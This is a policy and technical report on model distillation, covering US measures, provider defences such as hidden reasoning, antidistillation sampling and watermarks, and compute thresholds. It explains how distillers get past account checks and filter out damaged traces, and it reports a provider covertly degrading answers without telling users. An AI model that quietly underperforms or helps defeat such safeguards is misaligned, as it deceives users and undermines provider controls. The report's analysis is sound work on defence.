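
The White House set out its policy in NSTM-4, a memorandum Michael Kratsios issued on 23 April 2026. It describes the distillation campaigns as deliberate and industrial in scale, and commits the government to sharing information with American AI companies, helping them defend themselves, and holding the foreign developers accountable. The agencies shared some of this information in their September advisory. CNAS wants the NSA to also tell companies who is behind particular accounts and resellers, since providers may be unable to identify them from their own records.

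The day before the memorandum, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill on penalties, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283). The bill would require the State Department to assess distillation campaigns regularly and publish a list of those responsible. The interagency committee that decides on additions to the Entity List would have to consider adding each of them, and the president could freeze their American assets. The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged the government to pass it.

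何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, reports that critics think the bill defines the offence too broadly because it relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service. These terms are private contracts that differ between companies, and a company can change its own at any time. If breaking them could lead to federal sanctions, a provider would in effect write part of the law. The critics want the offence to require deliberate account fraud as well as systematic extraction. They also want a public summary of the evidence for each accusation, because the published list might otherwise depend on what AI companies chose to disclose.

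They have also asked for explicit protection for open-source work and safety research. Lambert similarly worries that action against Chinese companies will harm lawful work on open models such as Olmo 3, which learned mostly from Chinese open-weight teacher models. A law aimed at fraudulent accounts wouldn't affect that work, but a vaguer law against "distillation" might discourage it, particularly if a project used a Chinese model that had learned from Claude.

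Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, reaches much the same conclusion from a more hawkish position. Fedasiuk argues that a ban on distillation would be unenforceable, because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data, and that it would protect two or three leading companies but hurt every other American developer. Fedasiuk would instead sanction industrial-scale fraud, and expects that stopping it would slow Chinese progress without halting it.

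A milder bill appeared in October. CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) describes the AI Cyber Defense Act, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by organisations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a "distillation attack" in a way that excludes ordinary sharing between open-model developers. Pat Harrigan, one of the sponsors, thinks China is deliberately staying six to twelve months behind, copying American models for 5 to 10% of the cost until the American industry falters. That is speculation about Chinese strategy, and the longest recent estimate of the lag is ten months. Voluntary standards would be most useful to smaller developers, which often lack their own teams to detect misuse.

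### Sanctions and the gap in the export rules

The committee that decides on Entity List additions approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies in 2025, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, Stan (2026) reported in June in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian responded by urging the US to stop using trade and technology as political weapons, according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026). In mid-November, Hansen was still calling for the government to list the developers accused of distillation.

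The Commerce Department has meanwhile kept using the Entity List against chip smuggling. In late November it added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand that it considered likely to divert advanced chips (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026). Anyone sending them goods or technology covered by American export rules now needs a licence, which the department will normally refuse.

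Listing a company might not stop it from using Claude. CNAS explains that the Commerce Department doesn't currently count cloud computing or answers from an API as items under its export rules. An American provider would have to screen for listed companies and might be embarrassed to serve one, but it could perhaps do so legally. Z.AI's history suggests that a listing may achieve little. The Commerce Department listed the company, then better known as Zhipu, in January 2025, and the US agencies say that by mid-2026 it had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5. The listing added little because OpenAI already excluded customers in China, a rule Z.AI was allegedly evading.

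The Commerce Department's November rule on overseas data centres closed part of the gap in hardware controls. The Select Committee on the CCP welcomed it in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as a way to stop Chinese companies from reaching advanced American chips remotely. The rule seems to target companies that rent large amounts of computing power to run their own software. It apparently doesn't cover developers who send questions to someone else's model and receive only text.

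CNAS recommends two ways to regulate API use. Congress could pass the Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683), which would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access through cloud services and APIs. Or the president could declare a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and forbid Americans to provide AI services to particular foreign companies. CNAS recommends first freezing the assets of resellers involved in known campaigns and barring American providers from serving the Chinese developers, then freezing the developers' assets only if they continue. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese developers that had built their models on "theft".

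Asset freezes would probably do more than another ban on access. They could make it harder for a reseller to receive payments, or for a developer with customers abroad to do business through Western banks. But they would apply mainly to transactions with an American connection, and a reseller that sells to Chinese customers through Chinese payment services may have few of those.

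## Limiting what a model's answers teach

Account checks miss some of the developers that providers want to exclude, so providers also try to make their models' answers less useful for training. They can hide the reasoning, alter the text, mark it so that they can later recognise a model trained on it, or keep their best models off general sale. All of these measures also hurt honest customers, because clear reasoning helps people who read an answer as well as models that train on it.

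### Hiding the reasoning

The simplest defence is to show customers less. OpenAI gives them only summaries of its o-series models' reasoning, and Anthropic has done the same since Claude 4. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) also lists less visible changes. Many providers have restricted access to token probabilities, which used to be widely available. Anthropic stopped letting customers write the first words of the model's reply, starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

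GPT-5.3-Codex was the worst of the five teachers that Raoof and colleagues compared, possibly because its reasoning is hidden. In tests by Allouah and colleagues, a small student learned less from summaries of reasoning than from full traces, but generally more than from answers alone. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a defence is probably ineffective if what it reveals is enough to roughly reconstruct the reasoning, since later RL can make up for the imperfect data. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that researchers have also at times recovered hidden reasoning through faults that providers then fixed.

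Honest users who see only a summary of the model's reasoning lose the chance to check the reasoning itself. The summary can leave out the step where the reasoning went wrong, so a programmer whose agent has deleted the wrong file may not be able to find out why.

### Anthropic's preserved thinking rules

In autumn 2026 Anthropic began protecting Claude's reasoning more strictly. Its API returns the reasoning as an encrypted "thinking block", which the developer can't read but sends back with the next message so that Claude can continue from it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now checks whether the block comes back with the same system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), tools and messages that produced it. If any of these have changed, the API returns an error. Developers can instead choose to have the affected blocks removed, and Claude then answers without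 that reasoning.

Anthropic says that altering the earlier part of a conversation is a common technique in illicit distillation. It applied the rule first to new accounts, where it sees the most abuse:

| Models | Accounts created from 31 August 2026 | Older accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Covered | Covered |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Covered | Not covered |

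The rule also covers customers who reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. This is useful because Anthropic may be unable to look for distillation in that traffic. The check doesn't require identifying the customer.

On Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, a thinking block also works only for the account that created it, or for a linked account. Anthropic gives privacy as one reason, since a leaked transcript might otherwise expose the reasoning in it. The other reason is that a banned distiller can't easily move its collected transcripts to a new account, so it may lose more from a ban than the price of that account.

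Developers of long-running agents are affected most. They often summarise older parts of a conversation to shorten it, add reminders, or change the available tools partway through, any of which can now cause errors. Anthropic offers its own ways to summarise conversations and change tools, but developers have to rework their software to use them. Removing the thinking blocks avoids the errors but can greatly increase the number of tokens Claude writes, so Anthropic recommends it only as a stopgap. People who use Claude through Anthropic's own apps don't have to change anything.

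The rules protect only the reasoning. A distiller can still collect final answers, code, tool commands and grades, which are enough for most methods that need only text. Anthropic has published no figures on how much distillation the rules prevent.

### Antidistillation sampling

A provider that wants to keep showing its reasoning could instead change the text so that a student learns less from it. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposed the best-known way to do this. The provider doesn't know what model a distiller will train, so it uses a small model, called a proxy student, to estimate which tokens would make a student worse.

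The provider chooses a task, such as solving mathematics problems, and finds the small change to the proxy's parameters that would most harm its performance on that task. It saves a second copy of the proxy with that change. Each time the teacher is about to write a token, both copies compute the probability of each candidate. A token gets a bonus if the damaged copy gives it a higher probability than the original does, because learning to write that token is likely to change a student's parameters in the same harmful direction.

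Write $p$ for the teacher's probabilities, $q$ for the proxy's and $q'$ for the damaged copy's. The score of a possible next token $y_t$ is then

$$\frac{\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\tau}+\lambda\,\frac{\log q'(y_t\mid y_{<t})-\log q(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\epsilon}$$

Here $\tau$ is the temperature, $\epsilon$ is the size of the change to the proxy, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the temperature is 1, the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the second token's score gets a bonus of 0.5. The bonus multiplies that token's weight by about 1.65, so the probabilities become 48% and 52%.

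Savani and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling with DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model as the teacher, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as the proxy and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the real student. They compared it with raising the temperature, which also makes traces worse. Raising the temperature enough to leave the student worse off than with no distillation reduced the teacher's own accuracy to 20%. With antidistillation sampling, the teacher could still score 70% for the same effect on the student. The defence worked even though the proxy and the student came from different model families, so the provider doesn't need to guess the student's family correctly.

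A teacher accuracy of 70% is still a large loss, since the same model scores about 87% on the easier of the two benchmarks without a defence. Libon and colleagues estimate that the defence lowers the student's accuracy by roughly 40% while lowering the teacher's by 20%.

Readers also get worse explanations. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes traces that switched languages or became incoherent even though the final answer was right. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) shows one that looked acceptable for a few sentences and then kept repeating a single character. A distiller can also spot damage this obvious and avoid the affected text.

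### The Distillation Game

Most tests of these defences assumed that the distiller would train on every trace equally, but a sensible developer would look at the data first. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah and colleagues, May 2026) modelled the provider and the distiller as opponents who respond to each other.

Let $v(x,y)$ be the value of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ as training data, meaning how much it would improve the student. The provider starts with its ordinary model $p$ and releases an altered version $r$. The student then gives more weight to some of the released answers than to others, which produces an effective mix $s$. The game is

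$$\min_{r\,:\,\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p)\,\le\,a}\;\;\max_{s\,:\,\mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,r)\,\le\,b}\;\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim s}\bigl[v(x,y)\bigr]$$

The student chooses the mix of released answers with the highest average value, and the provider chooses the release that makes that value as low as possible. The limit $a$ restricts how far the provider may depart from its ordinary model, which protects customers. The student can favour some released answers over others but can't invent new ones, and the limit $b$ restricts how selective it may be. If $b$ is zero, the student trains on all the released answers equally.

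If one side's choice is fixed, the other's best response has a simple form:

$$s^*(y\mid x)\propto r(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta\,v(x,y)}\qquad\qquad r^*(y\mid x)\propto p(y\mid x)\,e^{-\lambda\,v(x,y)}$$

The weight the student gives an answer should grow exponentially with the answer's value. With $\eta = 0.5$, the setting in the experiments, an answer worth two units more than another gets about 2.7 times the weight. The provider should make answers exponentially rarer as their value increases. The parameters $\eta$ and $\lambda$ depend on how much freedom each side has.

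The provider needs a way to estimate value. Antidistillation sampling approximates the provider's best response when value means the improvement that one small training step on the answer would bring. Calculating this while the teacher writes is slow, so Allouah and colleagues also tried a cheaper measure, the gap $\log p - \log q$ between the teacher's and the proxy's log-probabilities. An answer that the teacher finds likely and the proxy finds unlikely probably contains something the proxy hasn't learned. With this measure, the provider's best response becomes

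$$r^*(y\mid x)\propto p(y\mid x)^{1-\lambda}\;q(y\mid x)^{\lambda}$$

In practice, the provider applies this method, called the Product-of-Experts defence, one token at a time. Suppose the teacher assigns the right next step a probability of 80% and a wrong one 20%, while the proxy assigns them 20% and 80%. At the strength used for GSM8K, $\lambda = 0.65$, the right step's probability falls to about 40%. The defence takes less computation than antidistillation sampling because it needs only the two models' ordinary probabilities.

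### What the defences achieved

The experiments used the same teacher, proxy and student models as Savani and colleagues. All figures except the last column are percentages of questions answered correctly:

| Benchmark and defence | Teacher | Student, all traces equal | Student, useful traces favoured | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87 | 57 | 57 | 1.0× |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82 | 34 | 52 | 2.9× |
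| GSM8K, Product-of-Experts | 82 | 39 | 49 | 1.6× |
| MATH, none | 62 | 15 | 15 | 1.0× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61 | 9 | 13 | 3.9× |
| MATH, Product-of-Experts | 60 | 9 | 13 | 2.3× |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling took 23 points off the score of a student that treated all traces equally. When the student favoured useful traces, it lost only about 5 points, roughly as much as the teacher lost, so the defence harms customers who use the teacher about as much as it harms the distiller. It also makes each answer take nearly three times as long to generate. Product-of-Experts did slightly better against the selective student and added only about a third as much time.

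These results probably overstate how well the defences work, because the selective student only reweighted traces it already had, without asking further questions or repairing any traces. When Libon and colleagues deleted the repetitive passages that antidistillation sampling often produces, even a student that used all the traces equally did significantly better. They argue that nobody can say whether a defence works without specifying how many queries the distiller can make, how many different prompts it has and what the API lets it do.

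Deleting bad data explains only part of the effect of reweighting. Allouah and colleagues also tried removing any trace that contained characters from an unexpected script or the same token more than eight times in a row. This added 3 points for a student trained on traces from antidistillation sampling and 5 for one trained on traces from Product-of-Experts, but students trained with more weight on useful traces still scored 13 to 16 points higher.

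The defences can also make the provider's own model less accurate. When the researchers replaced the 3-billion-parameter proxy with one half the size and left the strength of antidistillation sampling unchanged, the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 21%. Retuning the strength brought it back to 82%. With Product-of-Experts at its original strength, the teacher still scored 78%. A provider would have to repeat this tuning whenever it changed the teacher or the proxy, and a mistake would affect every customer.

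Product-of-Experts damaged the explanations less than antidistillation sampling did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated each trace on how well a reader could check its steps, and the ratings for Product-of-Experts were much closer to those for the undefended teacher. A person who rated 30 of the traces without knowing their origin largely agreed with Claude's ratings. Antidistillation sampling sometimes ruined a trace. In one example, the teacher was asked how many seats would be empty on an aeroplane, and it repeated the question and the word "raid" without doing any arithmetic.

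### Rewriting traces and other variants

Another approach is to let the teacher reason normally and rewrite the trace afterwards. One team reported that this cut a student's GSM8K score from 57.7% to 8.6% while the teacher's rose slightly, which looks far better than any result in the table. But Allouah and colleagues examined the published training data and found that the median trace had shrunk from 240 words to 2, and that almost three-quarters of the rewritten traces had five words or fewer. The method worked mostly by deleting the reasoning, so honest readers would lose as much as they do when a provider hides it.

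Newer proposals are meant to be more selective. *Hiding in Plain Sight* targets the sentences where the teacher backtracks or changes course. Spoiling these sentences hurt the student much more than spoiling random ones, so they seem to contain much of what a student learns. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) instead gives the traces a disruptive style, on the theory that students improve largely by copying the style of good reasoning. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) makes the presentation more complex to distract the student from the underlying reasoning. It also notes that, with earlier methods, stronger protection tends to make the teacher less accurate and its language less natural.

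All this evidence comes from small models. GSM8K is easy, and on MATH the undefended student scored only 15%, so a defence could not lower its score much. Nobody has shown how these methods affect a frontier model's work on long software tasks, or a student with hundreds of billions of parameters. Product-of-Experts may be particularly unsuitable for hard problems, since it makes the teacher avoid steps that a small model wouldn't take, and customers pay for a frontier model largely to get those steps.

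The methods also protect full reasoning traces, which the leading American providers already hide. The methods might let a provider show these traces again, but the results so far are too weak to make that attractive.

### Worse answers for suspected distillers

A provider could limit the harm to honest customers by altering only the answers it sends to users it suspects of distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend this in their September advisory, which urges companies to "subtly alter responses" to make distillation less useful. According to TNW's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies want companies to tell legitimate researchers, but not suspects, about the changes.

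Altering answers may work better than refusing to give them, because a distiller who doesn't know about the change may spend money training on bad data, while one who is refused will just try another account. But Chinese developers already test answers for tampering, according to the same advisory. The alteration has to spoil the training but be small enough to pass those tests. The experiments on antidistillation sampling suggest that this is difficult.

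The people most at risk are honest customers whom the provider wrongly suspects. TNW points out that they would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. Even a fairly accurate detector can flag several honest accounts for every fraudulent one. An honest customer who is banned can appeal or go elsewhere, but one who gets a subtly wrong answer might use it in an engineering design or a research paper.

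In February 2026, Anthropic said it was developing ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for distillation without making the service worse for legitimate customers. Libon and colleagues describe two measures revealed by a leak of Claude Code's source code. One quietly added decoy material to sessions, and the other replaced some of Claude's reasoning with summaries.

A bigger dispute followed the release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, drew attention to a passage in the model's system card, the document that describes its testing and safeguards. Anthropic had said it would deliberately make Fable 5 less effective at helping people build frontier language models, without telling users when this happened. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

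This hidden safeguard covered work such as designing AI chips or building the systems that run large training jobs, not distillation. Fable 5 had a separate safeguard for suspected distillation, which was visible from the start. But the hidden one worked much as the agencies later recommended, by making answers worse without notifying the user.

In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reports that AI researchers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". The company backed down within two days of releasing the model. Willison quotes its apology, in which it called the decision "the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them for weaknesses. It said a hidden safeguard could be narrower, which let it release the model quickly with very few false alarms, but concluded that users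 should know what safeguards exist and why.

The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes what now happens when Fable 5's classifiers detect a distillation attempt or another restricted request. In Anthropic's apps, an older model (Claude Opus 4.8 at the time) answers instead, and the app notifies the user. The API refuses the request and gives a reason, unless the developer has set the older model to answer instead. Anthropic admitted that it put broad coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner, so some honest users get a weaker answer or none, though they know this has happened and can rephrase the request.

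A distiller gets the same information. The strongest model often isn't the best teacher, so the distiller may also find Opus 4.8's answers useful.

### Marking the answers

Watermarks in a teacher model's output may help its provider prove later that a student was trained on that output, though they don't stop the student from learning. In a common design, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine how the vocabulary is split into "green" and "red" lists, and the teacher picks green tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. Readers are unlikely to notice, but a student trained on enough of the text may also start to pick green tokens more often.

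Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step and a suspect model writes 10,000 tokens. An unmarked model should produce about 5,000 green tokens. If tokens behaved like independent coin tosses, a count of 5,200 or more would occur by chance about once in 30,000 tries. The provider needs only the suspect model's text to run the test, and anyone can generate that from an open-weight model.

An inherited watermark would be evidence that a model had trained on a provider's answers, which the accusations against Chinese companies mostly lack.

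A false match could lead to sanctions against an innocent company, so error rates matter a great deal. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) describes a method whose p-value gives an upper limit on the rate of false alarms. The researchers checked it on GSM8K with 100 marked student models and 100 unmarked ones, and noted that the real proportions could be very different. If 5 models out of 100 had trained on a provider's outputs, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 5 of the others, so about half of its accusations would be false even if it caught every guilty developer.

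*Watermark Basins* (2026) describes much larger tests, covering 1,200 student models of 24 designs, with between 135 million and 8.2 billion parameters. These tests also set the false-alarm rate at 5%, which is reasonable for research but much too high for a public accusation.

Showing that false alarms are rare requires testing many unmarked models. *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026) tested ten unmarked teachers with one key each and got no false alarms, which shows only that the true rate is probably below 26%. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 unmarked models with no false alarms. The paper also tried 100 keys on each model, and all the false alarms came from the same two keys. A test can therefore have a low average error rate and still be unreliable for the key a provider uses.

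A true match could also have an innocent explanation. Watermarked answers would spread across the web, as DeepSeek says OpenAI's answers did, and a developer could pick them up without opening an account. The provider would need to show that the mark was too strong to have come from ordinary web text.

Watermarks probably harm honest users less than the other defences do. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) warns that watermarks can make a model less useful, and that the provider has to add them before release. Watermarks can't identify student models already trained on unmarked answers.

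### Keeping the strongest models back

The most effective way to stop people from distilling a model is not to sell access to it. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos in April 2026, although it was mainly worried about people using the model for hacking. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that only 40 organisations in the United States and Britain had access, all of them suppliers of technology for critical infrastructure. Even so, Anthropic was soon investigating claims that unauthorised users had gained access.

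In practice, the restriction on the April model lasted about two months. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It has the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5, which Anthropic rated above the April model, and differs from it only in its safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. A distiller who wanted the April model's general abilities could then turn to Fable 5, but still had to get past its safeguards.

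A longer delay would hold distillers back further, but the provider would lose sales, and a competitor might release something similar. It also wouldn't protect the weights from theft. Anthropic thought that a determined attempt by a sophisticated state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unrestricted biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights. A state that succeeded would not need to distil the model.

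Restricting access harms the honest users it excludes far more than the other defences do, because they can't use the model at all. The organisations that get access are mostly large or well connected. A hospital, a small software company or a university laboratory may have equally good uses for the model but have to wait for a public version.

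## What distillation costs in compute, and whether a training cap would count it

Training a student model on a teacher's answers takes little computation. DeepSeek trained its 32-billion-parameter student on R1's examples with less than a thousandth of the computation that went into R1. A cap set anywhere near frontier scale would not stop a run of that size, so the cap's effect on distillation depends on what else the rules count, such as the training of the student's base model or of the teacher.

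### Training on the teacher's text

For each token, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. Training on $D$ tokens therefore takes about

$$C_{\text{train}} \approx 6\,N\,D$$

In the FLOP formula, $N$ is the number of active parameters, the ones a model uses for any given token. R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters per token, while the student uses all 32 billion of its own. The formula leaves out the compute needed to relate each token to the ones before it, which becomes significant in very long texts.

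For 4 billion tokens, the student needs $6 \times 32\text{ billion} \times 4\text{ billion}$, or about $8\times10^{20}$ FLOP.

The exact token count matters little. The averages in *DeepSeek-R1* give 4.3 billion tokens, which Epoch AI rounded to about 4 billion in its April essay. Even the higher estimate of 6.4 billion that CNAS cites would raise the compute for one pass to only $1.2\times10^{21}$ FLOP.

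Repeated passes over the data matter more. DeepSeek made two or three, so training the student took between $1.7\times10^{21}$ and $2.5\times10^{21}$ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took $4\times10^{24}$ FLOP, which is 1,600 to 2,400 times as much. That estimate looks sound, because the formula gives $3.3\times10^{24}$ FLOP for pre-training R1's base model alone.

### The teacher's text, the base model and later RL

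Writing text takes only the prediction step, so a teacher with $N_T$ active parameters needs about

$$C_{\text{generate}} \approx 2\,N_T\,D$$

A model with $N$ active parameters uses about $2ND$ FLOP to produce $D$ tokens. If DeepSeek's models wrote all 4.3 billion tokens, that took about $3\times10^{20}$ FLOP, less than one pass of the student's training. But DeepSeek also generated attempts that it threw away, and if it made ten for every one it kept, the total would be $3\times10^{21}$ FLOP, more than three passes of training.

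Operation counts also understate how long generation occupies the chips, which often sit partly idle while a model writes one token at a time. DeepSeek spent 5,000 chip-hours creating its fine-tuning data. Training the 32-billion-parameter student for three passes would take about 1,700 chip-hours on the same hardware, assuming it ran at 40% of peak speed. A state short of chips therefore saves more chip time than the FLOP figures suggest if a foreign provider's machines write the text.

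Pre-training the student's base model takes far more compute than either. Llama-3.1-8B, which DeepSeek used as one of its students, was pre-trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. This used about $7.5\times10^{23}$ FLOP, 3,600 times as much as one pass through the R1 data. A 32-billion-parameter model pre-trained on the same amount of text would need $3\times10^{24}$ FLOP, nearly as much as R1.

RL after distillation adds to the total too. The student generates attempts and trains on them, which takes about eight operations per parameter per token. DeepSeek's RL run on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base involved at least 5.1 million attempts. Their average length is not public, but at 10,000 tokens each, a run like that would take $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP, five times as much as three passes of distillation. If every attempt had reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, the run would have taken $4.3\times10^{22}$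 FLOP.

A developer could also distil on a much larger scale. The large case in the table below uses 400 billion tokens, the top of Lambert's range for what three Chinese companies collected from Claude.

| Computation | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher writes the R1 data | 2 × 37 billion × 4.3 billion | $3.2\times10^{20}$ |
| Student trains on it, one pass | 6 × 32 billion × 4.3 billion | $8.3\times10^{20}$ |
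| Student trains on it, three passes | 3 × the line above | $2.5\times10^{21}$ |
| Later RL, 10,000 tokens per attempt | 8 × 32 billion × 51 billion | $1.3\times10^{22}$ |
| Large case, one pass | 6 × 32 billion × 400 billion | $7.7\times10^{22}$ |
| Base model on 15.6 trillion tokens | 6 × 32 billion × 15.6 trillion | $3.0\times10^{24}$ |
| R1, including its base model | Epoch AI's estimate | $4\times10^{24}$ |

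In the large case, Epoch AI estimated MiniMax's share of the Claude data at about 100 billion tokens. Training the same student on that much data would take $1.9\times10^{22}$ FLOP, which is still only about a fiftieth of R1's computation.

### What European and Californian law counts

The European Union's AI Act uses a compute threshold to trigger extra duties, but it does not forbid large training runs. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP in total. The provider must then do more to assess and reduce the model's risks. Under Recital 111, the total includes the compute for everything done before release to improve the model's capabilities, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

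A developer that runs its own teacher therefore has to count the compute the teacher uses to generate text. The rule is less clear when the developer buys the answers through an API. The recital has no exception for text generated on someone else's computers, but the buyer usually doesn't know how many parameters the teacher has, which makes the compute hard to estimate. The Commission issued guidelines on these obligations in July 2025. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, they require providers to count all computation that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters, including synthetic data generation.

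Counting the compute used to generate the student's training data adds little, but the total would rise a great deal if the teacher's own training also counted. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) suggests that the guidelines can require this when a provider makes a distilled or compressed version of a model. On that reading, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student would total about $7\times10^{24}$ FLOP if its base model had as much pre-training text as Llama 3, which is still below the threshold. A student of GPT-5 would be far above it, because Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's training took $6.6\times10^{25}$ FLOP.

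But the commentary discusses smaller variants of a larger model. A student that starts from a different company's base model and learns from a rival's answers might not count as a variant, especially if its developer never had the rival's weights.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties, only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. Fine-tuning and pre-training take the same computation per token on a given model, so token counts can be compared directly. For a base model pre-trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, the company would have to train on more than another 5.2 trillion. The usual kind of distillation falls far short of that. Three passes through the R1 data come to 13 billion tokens, about a four-hundredth of the threshold, and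 the large case comes to about a thirteenth.

California's SB 53 has a higher threshold, $10^{26}$ FLOP, and counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning and RL, so a developer can't reset the count by starting from a finished base model. But the total doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher.

### What a draft treaty would cap

Neither law limits how much computation a developer may use. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty that would. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of AI that surpasses people at all cognitive tasks. Their coalition, led by the United States and China, would enforce three thresholds:

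| Computation in a run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Post-training above $10^{23}$ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Above $10^{22}$ FLOP | Needs advance reporting and approval |

Any further training of a model that existed before the treaty counts as post-training. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models above $10^{24}$ FLOP existed in mid-2025. Many have open weights, so nobody could stop people from using them, but a separate limit on post-training could stop large modifications.

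No article of the draft mentions distillation. The draft defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, so the computation used to fine-tune the student counts, but the computation the teacher uses to generate training text doesn't. The draft explicitly includes reinforcement learning, so the computation the student uses to generate attempts during the run presumably counts too. Two developers could therefore use the same amount of computation to generate training text but have different totals under the cap, if one generated the text with the student during a reinforcement learning run and the other used a separate teacher.

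DeepSeek could have trained its 32-billion-parameter student under this treaty without having to report it. Three passes over the training data would use a quarter of the computation that triggers reporting and take less than two days on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, at the speed Scher and colleagues assume. The draft treaty lets people keep that many chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

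The large case would need approval, but it falls below the post-training limit if the developer goes through the data only once. Two passes would exceed the limit. A developer willing to cheat could finish one pass on 16 H100s in about eight weeks, and inspectors might have trouble finding a cluster that small.

The post-training limit also allows a good deal of RL. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from its V3 base model in 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each. Even if every attempt had reached the maximum length, the training would have used less than $10^{23}$ FLOP. So a state that already had a base model as good as V3's could repeat that training under the treaty, if the inspectors approved it.

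The limits apply to each training run, and the treaty's articles on definitions and training contain no rule for adding successive runs together. Another article restricts research on training methods designed to evade the thresholds, and the treaty's technical body might use it against a developer that split one large run into several. A limit on each model's total post-training would be simpler.

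Scher and colleagues' draft gives inspectors ways to notice distillation in the runs that need approval. The developer must hand over its training code and give supervised access to all its training data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing, and they may allow only techniques on an official whitelist. The draft's definition of frontier training methods includes data generation, so the technical body could leave training on a stronger model's answers off the whitelist. The technical body could also ask for copies of the model during and after training.

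If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, a sister version published on the website of a book by MIRI's leaders, sets the same caps but is more lenient on approval. The developer may go ahead if the inspecting agency doesn't reply or extend the deadline within 30 days. That would be a weak safeguard against distillation, because inspectors can detect it only if somebody examines the data.

This treaty would stop frontier training in the United States and China too. Distillation could still spread the abilities of existing models, but developers would have no new frontier models to distill. A cap that applied to only one state would be easier to get around, because its developers could keep distilling foreign models that improved every few months. Scher and colleagues suggest that treaty members could, if necessary, bar countries outside the treaty from using AI models through APIs.

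### Choosing what to charge to the student

The result depends heavily on what the rules include. This table uses R1 as the teacher in both cases and assumes a 32-billion-parameter base model with 15.6 trillion tokens of pre-training:

| What counts | Three passes through the R1 data | Large case, one pass |
|---|---|---|
| New run only | $2.5\times10^{21}$ | $7.7\times10^{22}$ |
| New run and the teacher's writing | $2.8\times10^{21}$ | $1.1\times10^{23}$ |
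| New run and the base model's training | $3.0\times10^{24}$ | $3.1\times10^{24}$ |
| New run, base model's training and teacher's training | $7.0\times10^{24}$ | $7.1\times10^{24}$ |

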